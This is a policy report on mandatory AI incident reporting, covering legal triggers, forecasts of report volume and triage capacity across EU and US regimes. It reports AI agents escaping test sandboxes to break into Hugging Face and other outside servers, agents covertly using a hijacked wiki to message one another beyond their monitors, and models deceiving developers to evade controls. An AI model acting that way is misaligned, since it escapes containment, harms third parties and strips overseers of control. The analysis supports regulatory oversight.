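# Volume, Triage and Signal Quality in Mandatory AI Incident Reporting

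## How mandatory AI incident reporting works, and what low-value reports do to it

Mandatory AI incident reporting laws require companies that build or supply AI systems to tell a public authority when one of those systems causes serious harm or, under some laws, behaves in a way that makes serious harm more likely. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since 2024. Companies know much more about their own systems' failures than governments do, and may be reluctant to disclose them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, give this knowledge gap as the reason for making reporting compulsory.

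The filer is the company or person that submits a report. The receiving office is the authority that receives reports and decides what happens to them. The trigger is the legal test that makes an event reportable.

Mandatory reporting also brings in low-value reports, which the receiving office cannot usefully act on because they are false, trivial, incomplete or repeats of something already reported. If the office has a fixed staff, reading them leaves less time for the other reports. How many it can handle depends on its size. The example used here is an invented office that receives 12,000 reports a year and has 10 analysts to read them.

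"Incident" has no settled meaning. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use the word for events that caused real-world harm and for near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Legislators have mostly covered a narrower range of events. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that the EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", and imposes no duty to report incidents that are not serious.

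### From event to action

An event becomes a report only if somebody notices it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies detect incidents. Automated classifiers screen user inputs and system outputs in real time, slower and more thorough classifiers examine whatever the first ones flag, and other monitors periodically check the stored logs. Human operators have to sort the resulting alerts, which increase in number as the systems grow. The monitors also miss many incidents. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

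Next the company has to decide whether the event meets the reporting trigger, and lawyers can disagree about that. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models when the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require a report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that EU law did. OpenAI told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, about the incident.

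If the company files, the receiving office gives every report a first pass, a short look to decide whether it gets a full review. A full review examines one report in enough depth to decide on action. Triage means deciding which reports get attention first and which get none. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the authority has seven days from receiving a notification to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a product off the market. Meanwhile, the company must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes.

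A regulator can triage a report only after it arrives, so faster triage by the European Commission would not have brought in OpenAI's report on a hijacked German wiki any sooner. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over the dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, no monitoring caught this, and outside researchers found it. OpenAI's leadership knew for weeks before the company confirmed the incident on 5 September. The company also filed a report with the Commission, whose spokesperson would not say when it arrived but did say that such reports "are not just a tick-box". In November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent incidents there had been, where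 they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

### The AI regimes in December 2026

Five provisions matter most. In the EU, "high-risk" systems are those used in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement (listed in Annex III of the AI Act), or built into regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Models "with systemic risk" are the most capable general-purpose models. In the US laws, "frontier developers" are the companies that train the largest models.

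| Law | Filer | Recipient | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred; for some systems, the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 on paper; in effect 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
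| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if life is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
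| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | A state agency | Unconfirmed | Start of 2027 |

In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the EU's AI Act and postponed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. Article 73, which the Omnibus did not postpone, has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems. A company can hardly owe a report on a system before the rules that make it high-risk apply. Even after those dates, systems already on the market come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, with a separate 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities. Reports under Article 73 should therefore build up gradually.

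The delay may suit the offices that receive the reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that several member states had yet to appoint the authorities meant to supervise AI systems when the Omnibus appeared in July. The Commission's final guidance on Article 73 was also a year overdue.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is already in force. It obliges providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but doesn't set a specific number of days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for companies that have signed it. According to TNW, these are five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

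In the United States, three state laws share one definition of a reportable event, the "critical safety incident", but differ on timing. Sidhu and colleagues set out California's deadlines. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), which also gives the starting dates for all three states. The EU is no longer the only jurisdiction that mandates AI incident reporting, although that claim still circulates. Wei and Heim counted two jurisdictions with mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, the EU and China. In China, providers must report illegal content to the government. California's SB 53 has also required reporting since January 2026.

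### Three older systems

None of the AI reporting regimes has run long enough to show what happens when reports arrive in large numbers. Three American reporting systems outside AI have, and each works differently.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a private non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of child sexual exploitation online. US law requires online platforms to report apparent abuse material and certain related crimes once they know of them, and the public can report too. The Center's staff try to locate the child or suspect and pass the report to police, in the US often to a regional task force for internet crimes against children. The aim is to rescue children and arrest offenders, and a delay of days can matter. The Center received more than 20 million reports in 2024.

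Banks, casinos, brokers and money transmitters file suspicious activity reports. A bank that suspects money laundering, fraud or other financial crime must file one with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, generally within 30 days, and must not tell the customer. The reports go into a database that federal, state and local investigators search, often because a name has come up in a case they already have open. A report that no official reads on arrival can therefore still be useful years later, unlike most reports to the CyberTipline.

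The third system collects reports of the side effects of medicines. Drug manufacturers must report adverse events to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), within 15 days if the event is serious and absent from the drug's label. Doctors and patients may report through a voluntary channel called MedWatch. The FDA keeps the reports in a database long known as FAERS, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, where its safety staff look for harms too rare to show up in clinical trials. They can seldom tell from a single report whether the drug caused the event, so they look for a statistical signal, a pattern across many reports that suggests a problem.

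### Why a good detector raises mostly false flags

Low-value reports do not need careless companies. Arithmetic is enough, and it starts at the detection step.

Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 conversations with an automated detector, and 100 of them are serious. The base rate, which is the share of conversations that are serious, is 0.01%. The detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the serious conversations, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of the others unflagged.

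| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 949,905 | 949,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 95 of the 100 serious conversations. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,900, which comes to 49,995. Precision is the share of flagged events that prove to be serious, and here it is 95 out of 50,090, or 0.19%. Somebody reading the flags in random order would get through about 527 for each real case. In general, with base rate $b$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$:

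$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

When serious events are this rare, false flags far outnumber correct ones, so better specificity improves precision much more than better sensitivity does. Raising sensitivity to 100% would find the five missing cases but leave precision at 0.20%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the false flags to about 1,000 and lift precision to nearly 9%. For half of all flags to be right, specificity would have to reach about 99.99%. Precision also rises with the base rate. If 10,000 of the million conversations were serious, the original detector would have a precision of 16%.

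The base rate of AI incidents can be very low. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. That is about one organisation for every 47,000 runs.

### What low-value reports cost the receiving office

A careful company has its staff check the flags and files reports only on those that pass. But checking costs money, and a company that fears a penalty for missing something may prefer to file doubtful reports too, a practice called defensive reporting. If one company forwarded all 50,090 flags, the example office would receive more than four years' worth of its normal intake at once, with 95 serious cases among them.

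A weak report can create work for two or three bodies, beyond the time spent reading it, because legal duties attach to reports as they arrive. Under Article 73, the authority has seven days to act from the date it receives the notification. It must also notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted, and for incidents involving fundamental rights it must inform the national bodies that protect them. It can skip these steps only after reading the report closely enough to decide that no serious incident took place. When a provider reports to the AI Office, that office must pass the relevant information on to a national authority.

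Article 73 allows a company to send an incomplete first report when it needs to, as long as a complete one follows. This is sensible when an event is still unfolding, but it means that the earliest reports, which are the most likely to concern something urgent, will often be the hardest to assess.

So far the AI regimes have the opposite problem. Arnold and Llerena argue that the state laws catch too little. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and a report can contain little more than a date and a short summary. TNW calls OpenAI's wiki report the first serious incident report since the Commission gained the power to fine such companies. Nobody has yet observed a flood of AI incident reports, but it is reasonable to expect one. Article 73 will apply to a much larger group of companies from December 2027. Arnold and Llerena also propose a wider trigger that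 covers some events before any harm occurs, which would bring in more reports by design. They recognize the risk and suggest periodic and aggregated reports for events that need no rapid response.

### Urgent response and learning over time

How much noise an office can live with depends on what it wants the reports for. Wei and Heim offer the most systematic account of the choices. They compared incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From these and from the literature they drew seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ:

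- the policy goal, either safety learning or accountability for harm
- who submits reports and who receives them
- the type of incident, whether of safety, rights or security
- how far the risk has materialised, from a latent hazard through a near miss to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does afterwards, such as sharing information, auditing or taking regulatory action

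Wei and Heim find that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals favor opposite choices in the rest of the design. People report their own mistakes more freely when the recipient of the report cannot fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems, each with a single goal.

Wei and Heim leave emergencies out of their study, so urgent response is a third purpose in addition to their two, but their cases help show how it differs from learning. Extra reports are often useful for learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration collects reports of aircraft striking wildlife, and one study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that it received reports of 91% of strikes on commercial aircraft. Staff of its air traffic arm supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that had already come in from other sources. An analyst studying bird strikes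 can use those duplicates as extra evidence. It also matters little if a given report waits a month or turns out to be trivial, as long as the errors are not all biased in the same direction.

An office that has to stop harm in progress, by contrast, can tolerate low-value reports only if it can quickly pick out the urgent ones and put them first. The example office receives about 1,000 reports a month. If its analysts read them in order of arrival, every low-value report ahead of an urgent one delays it, and a duplicate does so as much as any other. One option is to separate the two uses, as in dam safety. The National Performance of Dams Program keeps a directory of past incidents for study and a separate database for real-time incident notifications.

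The EU uses one reporting channel for several purposes. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice announcing the draft guidance, lists the aims of Article 73 as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. All reports go to the same authority, and only the deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days separate urgent reports from the rest. California's law comes closer to creating separate channels. A developer that sees an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, while other critical safety incidents must be reported to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

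## Estimating how many reports will arrive and how many can be read

A receiving office can forecast its intake by multiplying the number of companies that file ($n$), the number of possible incidents each company detects in a year ($d$), and the share of those incidents the company reports ($p$).

$$V = n \times d \times p$$

The example office's 12,000 reports could come from 600 companies that each detect 100 possible incidents a year and report 20 of them. If every company followed the law exactly, the share reported, $p$, would equal the share that meet the trigger. Defensive reporting raises $p$ and concealment lowers it. Errors in the three numbers multiply, so if each number is 50% higher than the office expected, the office gets 40,500 reports instead of 12,000.

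A new AI office has no filing history, so it has to borrow plausible values from older systems.

### What moved volume in older systems

The number of companies legally required to report is a poor predictor of $n$. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has registered more than 2,000 companies to report to its CyberTipline. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, just over 300 of them filed any reports in 2025, and five companies sent more than 75% of the 21.3 million total. Those five averaged over 3 million reports each, while the others that filed averaged fewer than 20,000.

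Bank reports are less concentrated and have grown steadily. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, after 4.3, 4.6 and 4.7 million in the three years before, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). About 335,000 institutions and other filers send FinCEN reports of some kind, an average of roughly 14 suspicious activity reports each. Filing is uneven here too, with the top ten filers sending about 45% of the reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). Still, a forecast that repeated the previous year's total would have been off by no more than about 7% each year.

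A change in the law can break that continuity. The REPORT Act of 2024 required online platforms to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, as they already had to report abuse imagery. In 2025 enticement reports rose 158%, to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports rose 323%. NCMEC attributes the clearer picture of trafficking directly to the Act. But NCMEC also describes growth in some of the crimes, such as financial sextortion, so the Act may not explain the whole increase in enticement reports.

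The CyberTipline's total barely changed from 2024, when it exceeded 20 million. Enticement reports rose by almost 900,000, and Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million reports about suspected material in training data. Together these exceed the growth in the total, so reports of other kinds must have fallen. An office that forecasts only its total can miss a category that has quadrupled.

Growth in user numbers may also increase report volume. Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, fitted a straight line to a decade of CyberTipline totals and found growth of about 3.93 million reports a year. Grimm attributes most of this to growth in social media accounts, and found that the Covid-19 pandemic, which several experts had blamed, made no statistically relevant difference. But Grimm also found that reports per 1,000 users rose from less than 1 to almost 8 over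 that decade. User growth could have contributed more than this rise only if the number of accounts had grown even faster, which is unlikely for platforms that were already very large. Better detection, or a greater readiness to report, probably contributed at least as much as user growth.

Grimm's data end in 2023, when the total was about 36 million reports. Two more years of the same growth would have brought it to about 44 million in 2025, slightly more than twice what the CyberTipline received. Meta filed more than 84% of all reports in every year from 2019 to 2023, so a change in one company's practice could change the trend in the total. Grimm found that most companies' counts did not follow a straight line, even though the total did.

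For cyber incidents there is only a forecast so far, and nobody has been able to check it. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require American organisations in 16 sectors to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA estimated in its 2024 proposal that the rule would cover up to 316,244 organisations and produce 210,525 reports over 11 years.

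If all the reports arrived between 2026 and 2033, CISA would receive about 26,000 a year, or one for every twelve organisations covered. Averaging the total over all 11 years gives about 19,000 a year, which is too low because the period ends in 2033, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*, and so includes years before the duty to report begins.

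That estimate depends heavily on what triggers a report. If every organisation filed one report a year, CISA would receive twelve times as many as it forecast. Some commenters worried that the proposed definition of a reportable incident would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026, a year after its legal deadline. It was still awaiting approval on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report.

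### Which AI regimes could face a flood

The laws for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois, and the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, apply to few companies. If ten companies each file one report a month, the receiving office gets 120 reports a year, and one analyst working half-time can review them all in full.

Large events don't necessarily produce many reports either. OpenAI's report on the German wiki covered the actions of thousands of agents, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Ten developers would each have to file more than three reports a day to fill the example office's 12,000 places. A company could file that many by automatically forwarding the output of its detectors, much as Amazon's 2025 reports swelled one category at the CyberTipline. But an office with ten filers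 can call the company responsible and agree on a better arrangement.

High-risk systems are harder to forecast because many more companies supply them. If 5,000 providers (an invented figure) filed at the rate CISA expects from its covered organisations, the authorities would together receive about 400 reports a year. At the banks' average rate, they would receive about 72,000.

The lower end looks more likely at first. Banks must report suspicions, while Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents, and its duties will in effect begin only in December 2027. Reports will also be spread unevenly across the EU, because each goes to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. The upper end becomes plausible if companies install automated monitoring and their lawyers advise them to report whenever in doubt.

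Public complaints could produce a large number of reports sooner. California's law also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and no compliance department filters what they send. If a chatbot has 100 million users and one in 10,000 complains each year, that is 10,000 reports a year about one product.

A number of public reports that is minor for a large clearing house can overwhelm a small authority. In 2025 the CyberTipline received about 21.2 million reports from companies and 170,193 from the public, less than 1% of the total. Those public reports alone would be 14 times the example office's entire annual intake.

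### Why press counts are a poor substitute

There are few filings to forecast from, so one alternative is to use news coverage of AI incidents. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) did this in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, as background to a simulation of how an overloaded supervisor might choose among reports. They took monthly counts for January 2018 to October 2024 from the OECD's AI incident monitor, which collects news stories from around the world. They then extended the series to 2030 by exponential smoothing, which gives the most recent months the most weight.

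The worst case assumed unchecked adoption of AI, the average case assumed regulation that slows the growth without stopping it, and the best case assumed strong oversight. Later counts from the same monitor allow a rough comparison.

| Period | Incidents and hazards per month |
|---|---|
| 2018 | About 20 |
| Late 2023 | Over 500 |
| Peak, early 2024 | 844 |
| 2025 | About 330 |
| Late November to early December 2026 | About 840 |
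| 2030, best case | Possibly below the 2024 level |
| 2030, average case | About 1,000 |
| 2030, worst case | Over 2,500 |

The 2025 figure comes from Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The latest figure is calculated from the running total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which rose from about 19,273 to about 19,660 in the two weeks to early December 2026, or about 28 new entries a day. Two weeks is a short sample, but the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives a similar average of 30 a day.

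In 2025 the forecast's best case seemed to be coming true, but by the end of 2026 the count had nearly reached the average case's level for 2030. Neither comparison is reliable, because the OECD changed its method in November 2024, just after the forecast's data end. Since then the OECD has used language models instead of older machine-learning techniques to select which news events to count, and it has been reclassifying its earlier entries to match. Some of the apparent fall in 2025 may therefore be due to the change in method.

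Even a consistent series would not measure the number of reports filed. The OECD counts both incidents that have caused harm and hazards that could plausibly lead to it. Of the 17 newest entries in early December 2026, 11 were hazards. They included a warning from the head of MI6, Tesla's plans for self-driving cars, and a fall in the price of bitcoin, which appeared twice. The other six included exam cheating, a romance scam and copied fabric designs. Probably none of the 17 would have required an AI company to file a report in the EU or the United States.

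The press also misses much of what the laws are meant to cover. A company's internal tests can go badly wrong without any journalist hearing of it. News coverage also depends on public interest. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's count is also global, so Cebrian and colleagues caution that a supervisor would have to adapt their figures to its own jurisdiction.

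Press-based counts of AI incidents differ widely. The AI Incident Database, whose editors add incidents from news reports, gained 148 entries from May to July 2026, or about 49 a month. Atherton (2026) explains that some of these came from older reporting and that the batch included a cluster of stories from Kosovo. Later that year, the OECD's monitor was growing about 17 times as fast. The gap comes mostly from differences in editorial rules, and a receiving office could justify very different staffing plans depending on which count it used.

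### What ten analysts can read

The example office's capacity is easier to calculate than its intake. Its 10 analysts each have 1,500 hours a year for handling reports, or 15,000 in total. A first pass takes 15 minutes per report, so first passes on 12,000 reports take 3,000 hours. A full review takes 6 hours, so the remaining 12,000 hours are enough for 2,000 full reviews, or one for every six reports.

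With $V$ reports a year and $H$ staff hours, the number of full reviews $R$ is

$$R = \frac{H - 0.25\,V}{6}$$

For every 24 additional reports, the office can complete one fewer full review, even if all 24 are worthless and the analysts discard them immediately. The table shows what happens as volume grows while staffing stays the same. Two of its rows apply the percentage increases that followed the REPORT Act to the example office's whole intake.

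| Reports a year | First-pass hours | Full reviews possible | Share reviewed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1,500 | 2,250 | 1 in 2.7 |
| 12,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 6 |
| 24,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 1 in 16 |
| 30,960 (up 158%) | 7,740 | 1,210 | 1 in 26 |
| 50,760 (up 323%) | 12,690 | 385 | 1 in 132 |
| 60,000 | 15,000 | 0 | None |

At 60,000 reports, the analysts spend the whole year on first passes and have no time for full reviews. Halving the baseline intake frees time for only 250 more full reviews, because first passes take up only a fifth of staff hours at that baseline. The main gain from a smaller intake is that each report is much more likely to get a full review.

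Each new analyst adds 250 full reviews. The office would need 20 analysts to keep reviewing one report in six at double the volume, and 50 to review all 12,000 reports in full.

CISA's plans suggest that ten analysts would be a small staff for this volume. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agency estimated the federal government's costs under CIRCIA at $1.2 billion over the 11 years, or about $5,700 for each expected report. At that rate, 12,000 reports would cost $68 million a year, though analysts' hours are only part of that total. King & Spalding reports that CISA asked for $116 million in additional funding to prepare.

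### Why waits grow before the office is full

Suppose the first pass sends 2,200 reports a year to full review and the analysts can complete 2,000. The backlog grows by 200 every year. After three years, 600 reports are waiting, and a new one waits more than three and a half months for review. Reordering the backlog changes which reports wait but does not shorten it. It keeps growing until the office hires more analysts, receives fewer reports or abandons some unread.

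Long waits begin well before that point, because reports do not arrive at an even pace. In a quiet week analysts may run out of reviews to do, and they cannot save the unused hours for a busy one. The example office can finish 40 reviews in a working week. If it normally receives 32 reports, it can clear 8 reports from a backlog each week, so a sudden batch of 40 extra reports takes five weeks to clear. If it normally receives 38, the same batch takes twenty weeks.

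Queueing theory has a standard approximation for the average wait before a review begins, due to the mathematician John Kingman:

$$\text{wait} \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2} \times \tau$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of capacity in use, and $\tau$ is the average time between completed reviews when the whole team is busy. For the example office, $\tau$ is one hour, since ten people working in parallel finish 2,000 reviews in a year of about 2,000 office hours. The terms $c_a$ and $c_s$ measure how irregular the gaps between arrivals and the review times are. Each is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If reports arrive independently of one another and review times vary a good deal, both are about 1 and the middle term drops out.

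AI incidents may well come in bursts, because many companies build on the same few models and one fault can affect them all at once. The last column of the table assumes $c_a = 3$, which makes every wait five times as long.

| Full reviews needed per year | Capacity in use | Average wait, independent arrivals | Average wait, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| 1,600 | 80% | 4 hours | 20 hours |
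| 1,800 | 90% | 9 hours | 45 hours |
| 1,900 | 95% | 19 hours | 95 hours |
| 1,980 | 99% | 99 hours | 495 hours |

The 495 hours are office hours, so they come to about twelve weeks. Going from 1,800 reviews to 1,980 adds 10% to the work but makes the average wait eleven times as long. The formula treats the ten analysts as one very fast reviewer, which overstates the wait when the workload is light but matters less as the workload grows.

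Article 73's seven-day limit for taking measures comes to about 40 office hours. If reports come in bursts, the average wait alone exceeds 40 hours once the example office uses about 89% of its capacity, and many reports will wait longer than the average. An office that has this deadline and does full reviews in order of arrival should plan for at most 1,700 a year, rather than the 2,000 given by the simple sum.

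## Deciding which events must be reported

A legislature has more control over a receiving office's workload than the office does, because the wording of the trigger largely decides what share of detected incidents companies report. Whoever writes a trigger has to make five choices:

- whether the event must have caused harm, or a near miss is enough
- how severe the harm must be
- how closely the AI system must be connected to the harm
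- how sure the company must be before it has to file
- which moment starts the deadline

Combining a short deadline with a demanding severity test produces low-value reports, even from careful companies. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, but only if the disruption is serious and irreversible, which may take weeks to establish. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, tells companies in this position to file an initial report anyway. Some of these reports will concern damage that engineers later repair, and which therefore did not meet the test.

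### How the AI regimes word their triggers

| Regime | Events covered | Near misses | Deadline runs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | No | Awareness of the incident |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Only if the company judges them material | Awareness that the model was involved |
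| California SB 53 (New York and Illinois share the definition) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Discovery of the incident (California) |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | Critical harm, or listed events showing an increased risk of it | Yes, for the listed events | Learning of the event, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
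| South Korea, guidelines for financial companies | AI incidents that risk becoming systemic | Yes | No fixed deadline ("immediately") |

In the EU, the number of reports will depend heavily on what "serious" means. The draft guidance counts harm to health as serious if it puts someone in hospital or prolongs a stay there. Damage to property counts only if it makes the item unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price, so €1,500 of damage to a €40,000 car would not count. Disruption to critical infrastructure must be irreversible, which includes the loss of a substation that takes years to replace but not a power cut that ends the next morning.

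The clause on fundamental rights doesn't contain the word "serious". Read literally, it would require a company to report its software's unlawful rejection of a single job applicant. The Commission's draft guidance therefore limits the clause to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. The draft gives volume as the reason, since without a filter authorities would receive information about incidents that need no action from them. But the guidance was still a draft in summer 2026, and guidance doesn't bind the courts, so a cautious company may well report the single rejection too.

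Under the EU's broad causal test, an AI system causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, even if a person made the last decision. The draft's examples include a system that misreads a medical scan, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. For most incidents, Article 73 requires a report once the company has established a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough.

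The code of practice for general-purpose models adds cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) doesn't list. It also defines near misses, but it leaves the company, the only party that can see them, to decide whether one matters and so whether anyone else hears of it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, explain that a near miss counts only if the company has reasonable grounds to think it has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. Even then, the AI Office would hear of it soonest through an update to the company's safety framework or model report, rather than through an incident report.

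New York changed its reporting trigger before the law took effect. Sidhu and colleagues describe an earlier version that tied reportable incidents to a critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Despite this high threshold, the text passed in June 2025 also covered some events that had harmed nobody. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request and the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but only if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York then adopted California's definition, which halves the casualty figure but leaves out most near misses.

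South Korea has the lowest threshold of any regime in the table. Its 2026 guidelines ask financial companies to report to their supervisor when an AI incident that could become systemic "has occurred or may occur". The company does not first have to assess how material the event is. However, the guidelines are voluntary, and Schwab and colleagues found no consequence for ignoring them. None of the twenty jurisdictions in their study, which include the EU but not the United States or China, has a binding duty to report near misses.

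Ten of the twenty have no AI incident reporting duty of their own. Several others rely on older duties, such as those for cyber incidents or suspected money laundering, whose triggers legislators wrote for other purposes. An AI incident that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not be reportable under them, however severe it is.

### When the deadline starts

Every regime in the table with a fixed deadline starts the clock when the company learns of an event rather than when it happens. Otherwise, the deadline could expire before anyone at the company knew about the event. Anthropic, for example, found its models' break-ins only by going back over old test runs.

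If the deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident, the company can delay it by not looking for incidents or by taking a long time to decide what it has found. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident, and a company could argue that it has discovered one only when its lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition. New York's original text started its 72-hour deadline once the company knew enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. That wording probably brings in some reports of events that turn out not to qualify. SB 53 makes it easier to file early by letting a developer amend its report when it learns more.

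### Why California's law missed the 2026 break-ins

The reporting trigger in California's SB 53 shows what happens when the wording is too narrow. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar events within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), and none of the incidents triggered the law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the reporting threshold.

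The law's earlier wording was broader. The table compares the July 2025 version of the bill, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), with the September 2025 version, which the same committee analysed shortly before the bill passed.

| Critical safety incident | July 2025 | September 2025 | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | Reportable in itself | Only if death or bodily injury results | No injury, and the target was another company's servers |
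| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property rights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Reportable, unless a test was designed to elicit the deception | Must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

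The Hugging Face incident partly fits the clause on catastrophic risk, whose definition lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the kinds of conduct that can create such a risk. But the incident was far below the required scale.

The narrowing probably mattered most in the clause on loss of control. Two models had left the environment that was supposed to contain them, which is a loss of control in any ordinary sense. Under the July 2025 wording, a lawyer could have argued that the cost of cleaning up Hugging Face's servers was damage to property rights, but the final wording rules that argument out.

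That leaves the deception clause, the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed. A model that breaks out of a test environment gets around its developer's controls, but it may do so by exploiting a software flaw, without deceiving anyone. The intrusion into Hugging Face was also aimed at a third party. And the company would have to accept that its model had demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The clause could be read in favor of reporting, but a company that didn't want to report had several good arguments against that reading.

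These limits were deliberate. The committee's September analysis lists the restriction to actual harm among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The restriction fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. The law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe timely reporting as a way to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", but an emerging risk has usually not injured anyone yet.

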